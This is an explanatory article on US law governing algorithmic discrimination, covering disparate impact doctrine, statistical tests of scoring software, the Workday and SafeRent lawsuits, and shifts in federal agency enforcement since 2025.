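# US law on algorithmic discrimination: disparate impact, federal agencies and state statutes

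## What disparate impact means and how it is tested on an algorithm

Employers, landlords and lenders in the United States use software to score applicants. A score can put Black applicants, women or another protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody who built or bought the software intended it. Congress has not passed a general statute on such scores, so people who challenge them rely mainly on two civil rights laws: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Some states and cities have added their own laws. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, counts the older statutes among the few tools available when hiring software violates workers' rights. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

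*Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (EEOC) protects against discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Lawyers distinguish two ways of violating it. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, as when a warehouse manager turns women away in the belief that they cannot lift heavy boxes. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face, whatever the intent. For example, a rule that every warehouse applicant must lift 100 pounds never mentions sex, but it may exclude far more women than men. The law firm Parsons Behle (2026) uses this example of a requirement that is illegal unless business necessity justifies it. Complaints about scoring software, including the claims against the hiring-software maker Workday and the tenant-screening company SafeRent, rely heavily on disparate impact because plaintiffs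 seldom have evidence of intent to exclude them.

### From Griggs to the 1991 amendment

The doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). At a power station in Draper, North Carolina, Duke Power had confined its Black employees to the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four all-white departments. The company dropped that policy in 1965 but required a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new hires outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white test takers and 6% of Black test takers passed a battery that included the same two tests.

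The court of appeals found no violation because it saw no discriminatory purpose, but the Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intent does not excuse procedures that operate as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to job capability. Duke Power had adopted both requirements without meaningful study of whether they predicted performance, and white employees hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well without diplomas. The Court added that Title VII does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications. Employers may use tests, but a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

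In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court made disparate impact cases harder to win. It held in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Antonio* that an employer need only produce some evidence of a business justification, and that the burden of persuasion stayed with the workers. HR-Guide's *EEO* says the Civil Rights Act of 1991 overturned that part of the decision. The Act wrote disparate impact into Title VII as section 703(k) and required the employer to "demonstrate" its justification. The U.S. Code (2010) defines that verb as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion, so the employer loses if the evidence on business necessity is evenly balanced.

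### The three steps, and processes that nobody can take apart

Under section 703(k), the plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even if the employer proves this, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Such an alternative is another practice that serves the same purpose with less harm to the group. Congress referred courts to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, for the meaning of "alternative".

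An employer cannot defeat the first step of a disparate impact claim by showing that its selection process produced a balanced workforce. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a fair overall result does not excuse a test that disproportionately excludes Black candidates along the way. A screening tool must therefore be tested on its own results, even if later stages of the process offset them.

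The word "particular" is a problem for people outside the employer. A rejected applicant cannot tell whether a résumé parser, a personality quiz or a ranking model caused the rejection. Under Title VII, if the plaintiff demonstrates that the elements of the decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This provision seems to suit the systems Burrows warns about, which reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

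Title VII lets a plaintiff challenge a whole decision-making process as one employment practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, but this provision may help plaintiffs less than it seems to. Even when software is opaque to applicants, an engineer can often isolate the effect of one input by switching it off, running the same applicants through again and comparing the results. An employer can offer that analysis to defeat the whole-process claim, though it would have to open the system to the plaintiff's experts to make the analysis convincing. Where one model produces one score, a plaintiff may not need the provision, because using that score is already a particular employment practice. The provision helps most where several tools and human reviewers contribute to a single decision and the employer kept no record of what each contributed.

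### Measuring the disparity

Suppose a screening tool passes 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 66 of 300 Black applicants. The selection rate, the share of a group that the tool passes, is 30% for white applicants and 22% for Black applicants. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For Black applicants, it is 0.22 / 0.30, or about 0.73.

Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb from 1978, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller difference may still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. In June 2026 the Justice Department called the guidelines that contain the rule unconstitutional, but Parsons Behle points out that the department's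 opinion is advisory and changed neither the guidelines nor Title VII. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues stress in *Auditing the Audits* that the rule was never the legal standard for discrimination.

Statistical significance concerns a different matter, namely whether chance could explain the gap. Overall the tool passed 366 of 1,300 people, a rate p of 28.2%. If both groups really had that rate, the gap between them would still vary from one batch of applicants to the next, with a standard error of

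√[p(1 − p)(1/1,000 + 1/300)] ≈ 0.030.

The observed gap of 0.08 is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred batches. According to the National Law Review, courts widely approve of the four-fifths rule but caution against applying it mechanically, and some also look for a gap of two or more "standard deviations", a test they borrowed from a jury-selection case.

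The two measures agree about this tool. They need not.

| White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 66 of 300 (22%) | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 2,600 of 10,000 (26%) | 0.87 | 6.3 |
| 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.67 | 0.5 |

With 10,000 applicants in each group, a ratio of 0.87 satisfies the four-fifths rule, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, and 400 more Black applicants would have passed at the white selection rate. With ten in each group, the ratio looks bad but means almost nothing, because one more Black applicant passing would erase the gap. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found that the rule can produce large errors, both false alarms and missed disparities. The larger sample is more typical of software. A popular tool scores so many people that nearly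 any gap is statistically significant, and the argument shifts to whether the gap is large enough to matter.

Neither figure proves causation. An employer can challenge the comparison, for instance by arguing that the pool included people who lacked a licence the job requires.

### Whether a good prediction is a defence

The employer responds that the score is job related because of how it trained and tested the tool. It trained the software on its own staff, finding patterns in old résumés that went with high performance ratings. The scores also correlate with the ratings of employees whose files it left out of the training data.

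Barocas and Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), worried that courts would too easily accept a model's ability to predict job performance as a justification for its disparate impact. Courts and the federal guidelines allow an employer to justify a practice by showing that it predicts performance, and finding predictors is all that data mining does. Title VII might then allow nearly any reasonably accurate model, including one whose correlations reproduce old prejudice, unless a plaintiff had a practical way to show that the correlations were spurious.

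Suppose white and Black employees perform equally well, but supervisors rate 40% of the white employees and 30% of the Black employees as strong. If applicants resemble those employees, a model that predicts the ratings perfectly will pass 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. The model will test as perfectly accurate, even though the whole disparity comes from the supervisors' ratings.

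A correlation between a test and supervisors' ratings may not be enough to justify the test. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that had validated employment tests against supervisors' rankings, because the supervisors had worked to a vague standard and nobody could tell what they had been judging. The federal guidelines that the Court cited in *Griggs* likewise called for a link to "important elements of work behavior", and a rating is only somebody's report of such behaviour. Kim went further in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), arguing that an unexplained correlation should not be enough for a model that disadvantages a protected group, and that the employer should have to show that the model is both statistically valid and substantively meaningful. The statute's reference to "the position in question" also helps plaintiffs, because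 a vendor's general score validated on sales staff at other companies is weak evidence about a position in accounting.

So a correlation with past ratings is, on its own, rather weak evidence of job-relatedness. Ratings also exist only for people the company hired, who may differ from those it turned away. If the employer has more objective measures, such as error rates or completed repairs, and the score predicts them for every group, the *Albemarle* objection mostly no longer applies. Barocas and Selbst's doubt then applies in full, because the disparity may reflect unequal schooling or unequal chances that the employer did not create. The plaintiff then has to rely on the third step.

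### Finding a less discriminatory algorithm

Suppose another model predicts performance just as well and also passes 366 people, but 288 of them are white and 78 are Black, twelve fewer white applicants and twelve more Black applicants than under the original model. The selection rates are now 28.8% for white applicants and 26% for Black applicants, the impact ratio rises to 0.90, and the gap shrinks to less than one standard error. If the plaintiff can present this model to the court and the employer refuses to adopt it, the employer can no longer rely on the business necessity defence to justify the original.

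Developers who train on the same data with different settings, or just a different random starting point, can get models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual people. A company could train many such models and keep the one with the smallest disparity. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) connects this "Rashomon effect" to the legal search for alternatives. It cites a 2022 complaint against the insurer State Farm, which raised the question of whether "substantially equally or more valid" ways of processing claims were available.

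Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), explain why that is harder than it sounds. Anyone who already knows how a group of employees turned out can construct a rule that fits those employees perfectly and has less disparity, but the rule may be useless for the next applicants. A fair comparison needs held-out data, meaning records that played no part in building or choosing the model. Without such data, they argue, no purely quantitative definition works, and courts have to rely on what is reasonable. They also found mathematical and computational limits on the search, but these are weak in a formal sense and leave room for useful searching in practice. If an expert tried a thousand models on the twelve people in the example and reported the best, some of that model's advantage would be luck, and the only way to find out how much would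 be to test it on new applicants.

A company searching for a less discriminatory model must also decide when to stop, because another round of training might always produce a better one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the company keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in disparate impact is large enough to justify another round. This would give the company definite evidence to show a court. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reviews a method for simple linear models that either finds a better model within the stated business constraints or establishes that none exists. It also criticises searching within a single type of model and proposes comparing across types.

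Finding an alternative is easier for the company than for the person suing it. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) observes that the straightforward methods require the trained model or a large part of its training data. A rejected applicant has neither. Some legal scholars therefore argue that companies have a duty to search for alternatives before they deploy a model. Section 703(k) does not expressly impose that duty. It requires the plaintiff to demonstrate the alternative, and the plaintiff may be able to attempt this only after a judge orders the company to hand over its files.

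### The ban on race-adjusted scores

An employer that sees the ratio of 0.73 may not fix it by keeping the model and lowering the passing score for Black applicants until 78 of them pass. Section 703(l), which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The employer could lawfully pass 78 of the 300 Black applicants by using a different model with a single cutoff for everyone.

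The repair has to come earlier, in the choice of inputs, the outcome to predict, or the model. It is harder to say how much attention to race the law permits in those choices. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had committed disparate treatment when it threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic candidates had scored well enough. The Court said an employer may do that only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. It left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

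Dropping an input that has little to do with the job fits easily within the design work that *Ricci* allows. Training a model with an explicit penalty for racial disparity is more open to legal challenge. The finished model may never use an applicant's race as an input, but its developer used race to shape every score, and an opponent could call that an indirect way of altering results. Critics see the same problem in picking the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models before anyone has applied, but this resembles permitted design work and is probably safer.

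### The Fair Housing Act version

The Fair Housing Act has no counterpart to section 703(k). For decades, disparate impact claims under the Act relied on lower-court decisions and, from 2013, on a regulation of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas organisation accused a state agency of granting too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Act allows disparate impact claims.

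Under what Justice Kennedy called a "robust causality" requirement, the plaintiff must point to a policy of the defendant's that causes the statistical disparity; the disparity alone is not enough. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, describes this as a strong causal connection between policy and effect. Courts have disagreed about what satisfies the requirement. In 2018 a federal appeals court let Latino tenants proceed against a trailer park that demanded proof of legal status from every adult, because the demand would predictably exclude more Latino than other tenants. In 2019 another rejected a challenge to landlords who refused housing vouchers, reasoning that the landlords had not created the racial make-up of voucher holders. A landlord who rejects people by credit-based score will cite the 2019 decision and say that the differences in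 credit history already existed. The tenant's best answer is that the landlord chose the score and the cutoff, and that this choice turns a difference in credit history into a refusal.

The later burdens also differ from Title VII's under the HUD rule, which the agency reinstated in 2023 and now proposes to delete (HUD 2026). The defendant must prove that its practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest. This is broader than job-relatedness, since a landlord has no "position in question" against which to validate a score. The plaintiff can then win by proving that a less discriminatory practice could serve the same interest, and need not show that the defendant refused to adopt it. HUD's 2020 rule, which a federal court blocked before it took effect, would have required an alternative without materially greater costs. HUD later took the view, quoted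 in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, that an alternative does not fail "simply because there will be some amount of increased cost".

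## Two lawsuits over scoring software: Workday and SafeRent

The three steps of a Title VII claim apply to an employer's practice, but many employers buy their screening software from another company. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued one such company, Workday, but not the employers that had rejected him. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's tools disadvantage applicants because of race, age and disability. No court has found that they do. *Louis v. SafeRent*, a parallel case in Massachusetts about a company that scored tenants, settled in 2024.

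### The vendor as the employer's agent

Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 on and got none of them. He followed links from sites such as LinkedIn to a Workday page and uploaded a résumé that listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college. Some employers also required a personality test, on which he says people with depression tend to do worse. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

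Mobley sued under Title VII, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), each of which counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company can be such an agent if employers hand it functions that they traditionally perform themselves. Judge Rita Lin had to assume at this stage that Mobley's factual allegations were true. On that assumption, Workday's software did more than apply its customers' criteria, because it recommended some applicants and rejected others. The EEOC, which has since retreated from disparate impact claims, had backed Mobley, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

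The judge contrasted Workday with a spreadsheet maker. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and drop everyone over 40, but the company that sold it would have no part in that choice. She also asked Workday's lawyers about a vendor that secretly built its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. They conceded that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening, so without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable if the employer didn't know.

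Agency in the ordinary legal sense requires the principal to have control over the agent, which makes Judge Lin's reasoning somewhat harder to defend. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in 1993 that individual supervisors are not liable as agents. Judge Lin distinguished that decision partly because nobody had alleged that Workday's customers tightly controlled its tools. But weaker control by customers also makes Workday look less like their agent. Chang responds in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers keep a right of control even if they seldom use it, since they can disable a feature, audit its output, override it or cancel the contract. That right is probably enough for agency, but it also lets Workday argue that a customer free to override a score made the decision itself.

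Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency failed. The statutes define an employment agency as a business that "procures" employees, which the judge took to mean finding candidates. Mobley had found the openings himself and encountered Workday only when he applied. Fetch, a newer Workday feature, suggests people to recruiters for open jobs, which seems closer to procurement. But it became part of the case only in July 2025, a year after the judge had dismissed this claim without leave to amend.

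The intentional discrimination claims failed too. Mobley argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but under Ninth Circuit precedent knowing that a policy harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. He may ask to restore these claims if he finds proof of intent during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

That left the disparate impact claim, which Judge Lin found plausible because of the number of rejections, their timing, the range of employers and the allegations about biased training data. At trial, a run of rejections would prove little, because only a comparison between groups can show a disparate impact. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, put the total for 2024 at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).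 That is roughly one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of an offer, about one person in 2,700 who sent 100 of them would get none. Real chances vary much more than that between people and jobs, so long runs of rejections should be more common, and many young white applicants will have them.

### The age collective

Claims under the ADEA can proceed as a collective action, which each person has to opt into. In the usual class action for damages, the judgment binds everyone who fits the class definition and has not opted out. Courts in the Ninth Circuit generally certify a collective in two stages. At the first stage, the plaintiffs need only make substantial allegations that the members are "similarly situated", and certification only leads to people receiving notice of the case. After discovery, the defendant can ask the judge to decertify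 the collective, and the judge then examines the evidence.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a nationwide collective in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). It covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and the result fell short of a recommendation. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the application automatically. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and rates the match with labels such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" could count as a denied recommendation, and the judge told the parties to work out where to set the cutoff.

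Workday objected that its customers choose which features to turn on, that any effect would vary with each employer's existing workforce, and that the applicants had different qualifications. Judge Lin answered that the "unified policy" was the use of Workday's AI recommendation system, and that the group's definition already excluded applicants screened only by the employer's own criteria. She therefore treated whether the system disadvantages people over 40 as a single question for the whole group, which statistics could answer even if some employers showed no disparity. An applicant's qualifications might affect damages, but even an unqualified applicant could complain of having to compete on unequal terms. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, but the judge replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason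 to withhold notice.

This reasoning depends on the assumption that the system works much the same way for different customers. Workday may contest that assumption at the second stage, and did so in November 2026. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Employment Law Worldview's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates*.

### Whether the age statute protects applicants

The collective also depends on a disputed reading of the ADEA, under which job applicants can bring disparate impact claims. The Act forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that deprives any individual of employment opportunities or harms "his status as an employee" because of age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the Act allows disparate impact claims, but the police officers who brought that case already had their jobs. The full Eleventh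 Circuit in 2016 and the full Seventh Circuit in 2019 held that applicants cannot bring such claims, since an applicant has no status as an employee. Congress added applicants to the matching provision of Title VII in 1972 but never added them to the ADEA provision.

On 6 March 2026 Judge Lin ruled for the applicants. Workday had cited failed attempts in Congress to amend the ADEA to cover applicants, but she replied that the Supreme Court has rejected arguments of that kind, HR Dive (2026) reported. Another judge on her court had sided with applicants in 2017. Workday argued that the 2017 decision was no longer valid after *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended courts' duty to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judge Lin found that the 2017 decision had not depended on such deference. She added that courts may still follow an agency's view if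 they find it persuasive, and that she was persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view on applicants.

The applicants have a good argument from the statute's purpose. On Workday's reading, an employer could adopt a neutral rule that excludes nearly everyone over 40, and the people excluded could not challenge its effect. The statute's wording is less favorable to the applicants' case, and two full appeals courts have found it decisive, so this ruling is among the more vulnerable in the case. In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

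Even if the ruling stands, an age claim under the ADEA is harder to win than a race claim under Title VII. An employer can defend itself by proving it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It does not have to prove business necessity, and the plaintiff cannot win by producing a less discriminatory alternative. Congress also did not extend to the ADEA the 1991 provision that lets a plaintiff challenge a decision-making process as a whole when its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

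### California law

The plaintiffs gained a second legal basis for their case in June 2026. They had added claims of race, sex and age discrimination under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, and Workday argued that the Act could not cover people who live outside California and apply for jobs outside the state. Judge Lin disagreed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also refused to make Workday's liability depend on whether its customers are liable. Under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities that the Act regulates.

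In 2024 the judge dismissed a different California claim, that Workday aided and abetted its customers' discrimination, because Mobley had not identified any employer that discriminated. Direct liability avoids that problem, and it may also preserve an age claim if a higher court rejects the March ruling on the ADEA.

Judge Lin let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, proceed with a disability claim. She alleges the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave or gaps in employment. The judge dismissed a race claim on behalf of an Asian American plaintiff and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. Workday called the lawsuit's claims false and said its technology "looks only at job qualifications", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*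 (2026), though that would not by itself rebut a disparate impact claim.

### The dispute over proof

Testing a tool for disparate impact requires each applicant's score, outcome and group membership. The plaintiffs have struggled to get this data. In a 2025 discovery order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Workday's statement that it had no group membership data for the material it had used to evaluate its models for bias. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it to give legal advice. Workday could advertise that it tests for bias without giving up the privilege.

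Magistrate Judge Beeler also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant records. Workday's standard contract says that customers own this content (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The contract allows Workday to release it under a court order, and in 2025 Judge Lin had thought this would probably let the parties identify whom to notify. Beeler held that the clause gave Workday no right to demand the records from its customers. Some of the employers that the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to get the data from Workday. The plaintiffs did win access to reports on the make-up of Workday's own workforce, because the company uses the same tools.

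The plaintiffs may have caused some of their own trouble. In January 2026, a week before their class certification motion was due, they asked for six more months and blamed Workday for turning over discovery material late and incompletely. Judge Lin said the evidence suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", Law360 reported. The lawyers' conduct could count against the plaintiffs again, because a judge can certify a class only after finding that its lawyers can represent it adequately.

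The plaintiffs filed the motion on 14 September 2026. They argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so that the software learns to prefer applicants who resemble the people already there. Workday denies this. On 10 November it opposed the motion, which by its account would create nationwide race, sex, age and disability classes with millions of members, and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. The figures in them are Workday's assertions, and no court has made findings on them:

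- More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective, and for the overwhelming majority Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
- Of the employers to which the plaintiffs' declarations relate, 112 had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not. Workday says the applicants report the same outcomes from both, either rejection or silence.
- The data from discovery contains no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.

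If the figure of nearly 500 is right, many of the 15,000 may not belong in the collective, because an employer that never turned a feature on cannot have received its score. The similar outcomes are weaker evidence. Suppose a feature cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 6%. It would have removed two in every five of their interviews, but their failure rate would have risen only from 90% to 94%, a difference that a set of personal declarations would hardly reveal. Finding such an effect requires comparing older and younger applicants at the 112 employers.

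The lack of ages is the more serious gap, though the plaintiffs may be able to estimate them. Judge Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years and work history could stand in for age, and in an earlier case against Google, her court had told the parties to work out how to use graduation dates this way. Such estimates would misclassify some people, such as those who graduated late, but could still support a statistical comparison. If the plaintiffs reach the second stage without any analysis of age, they will have little evidence to oppose Workday's motion.

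Workday also argues that the three challenged features (Candidate Skills Match, Fetch, and Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits an opening) are not uniform. It says that two companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them and makes its own decisions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let some 1.5 million women sue as a class because local managers had decided pay and promotions at their own discretion. The Court distinguished that situation from one in which an employer gives every applicant the same biased test. Mobley wants the judge to treat Workday's software like such a test, while Workday wants her to treat its customers' decisions like those of Wal-Mart's managers. Candidate Skills Match on its own seems closer to the test. All three features together, used over six years by hundreds of employers,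 are harder to treat as one practice, and the judge could certify narrower classes for single features.

She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their age claims individually, which few rejected applicants could afford.

### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied to rent an apartment using a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a low-income tenant's rent directly to the landlord. The management company rejected her because of her SafeRent score and would not reconsider when she offered references from earlier landlords. In 2022 she and another applicant sued SafeRent and the management company under the Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law.

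The plaintiffs alleged that the score weighted credit history heavily, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored the voucher. If the rent is $2,000 a month and the voucher covers $1,400, a tenant who stops paying puts only $600 a month at risk, but a score that ignores the voucher treats her as if she owed the full $2,000. Black and Hispanic applicants have lower credit scores on average and, the plaintiffs said, were more likely to hold vouchers, so relying on credit history while ignoring vouchers would disproportionately exclude them.

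SafeRent responded that it only supplied a score and that landlords made the decisions. In January 2023 the Justice Department and HUD filed a statement of interest, a brief the government files in a case to which it is not a party. They argued that the Fair Housing Act can apply to tenant-screening companies. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the disparate impact claim under the Act proceed against SafeRent. Like the ruling in Workday's case, hers addressed only whether the allegations were sufficient, not whether the score discriminated.

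SafeRent then settled for about $2.3 million without admitting liability, and Judge Kelley gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent also agreed that for five years it would not issue scores or accept-or-decline recommendations for applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation had validated the score. Landlords could still get the underlying background report and judge it themselves.

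SafeRent's role as a vendor caused the plaintiffs less difficulty than Workday's did because the two statutes are worded differently. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a dwelling, and it does not limit that ban to landlords. Title VII regulates employers, employment agencies and unions, so Mobley had to fit Workday into one of those categories first. The facts were also simpler in SafeRent, since Louis could name the score, the landlord that had used it and two specific features of its design, whereas many members of the age collective in Workday may not know whether any AI scored them.

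The settlement changed how SafeRent treats voucher holders nationwide, and Mobley has obtained less than that from Workday in nearly four years. But it left the main legal questions open, because the case ended before SafeRent had to prove that credit history predicts whether a voucher holder will pay her share of the rent, or the plaintiffs had to prove that another score would serve landlords as well. The agreement does not bind other screening companies, and its restrictions on SafeRent last only five years.

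## Federal agencies: the Blueprint, the joint statement and the reversal since 2025

The brief that the Justice Department and HUD filed against SafeRent in January 2023 was part of a wider effort to apply existing civil rights statutes to new software. The Blueprint and the joint statement, both from the same period, describe this approach, but neither made law. The statutes remain in force, but since 2025 federal agencies have given up most of their own enforcement against unintended discrimination.

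### The Blueprint and the joint statement

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. The Blueprint sets out five principles for automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. The systems should be safe and effective, and they should not discriminate. People should have control over data about them, know when a system is in use and why it reached its result, and be able to turn to a human being where appropriate.

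The Blueprint defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" based on a protected characteristic, which covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. It recommended that companies use representative data, guard against proxies for race or sex, and test for disparities before deployment and throughout use. It also called for an independent evaluator to report the results in plain language, and publicly whenever possible. Title VII does not require employers to take any of these steps in advance. If companies had complied, rejected applicants would have had much of the evidence that the plaintiffs suing Workday have struggled to get.

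Companies did not have to follow the Blueprint, which carried a disclaimer that it "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy" (quoted in HR Policy Association, 2022). It is now on the archived Biden White House website, where the contents are labeled as historical material.

The heads of four agencies made a claim with more law behind it in April 2023. Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, told companies that existing law applies to automated systems just as it applies to other practices. Each agency had its own statutes to enforce:

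| Agency | Main statutes | What it had done about automated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and other consumer finance laws | Told lenders that a complex or opaque model is no excuse for breaking these laws |
| Justice Department, Civil Rights Division | Fair Housing Act and other civil rights laws | Filed the brief on tenant screening |
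| EEOC | Title VII and the statutes on age, disability and genetic information | Published advice on hiring software and disability |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices | Warned about tools with discriminatory impacts; made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected |

The four officials traced bias to three sources. A dataset may be unrepresentative or reflect past prejudice. A model may be so opaque that even its developer cannot tell whether it is fair. Developers may misjudge the setting in which a customer will use the tool. Opacity fits this list a little less well because it hides a disparity rather than causing one. In a closing note, the officials acknowledged that the statement had no immediate legal effect and created no new rights.

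Two cases from later that year support the claim that existing law applies to software, at least when the facts are simple. In August 2023 iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China, settled with the EEOC for $365,000. According to the EEOC, the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and it rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them noticed after submitting two applications that differed only in the date of birth and getting an interview only for the younger version. An explicit age cutoff is disparate treatment whether software or a clerk applies it, although newspapers called this the EEOC's first AI settlement.

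The FTC's December 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came closer to addressing unintended harm. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that staff followed, searched or accused people as a result. The order banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. But the FTC relied on the ban on unfair practices, which covers substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, so it did not have to prove disparate impact under a civil rights statute. No agency pursued a disparate impact claim over a hiring or lending model through all three steps, and the closest the government came was to file briefs in private plaintiffs' suits.

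All four signatories of the joint statement left office in the first weeks of 2025, and the EEOC removed its advice on AI from its website in January. The FTC's website still has a copy of the statement. The statement's central claim remains correct because it rested on statutes Congress has not changed.

### From the executive order to the credit rule

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed executive order 14281, which told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as the law allows and to give low priority to enforcing statutes that include it. According to the order, in a passage the Justice Department later quoted, such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. A president can direct agencies in this way but cannot amend a statute or bind a court, so the order did not change employers' duties under Title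 VII.

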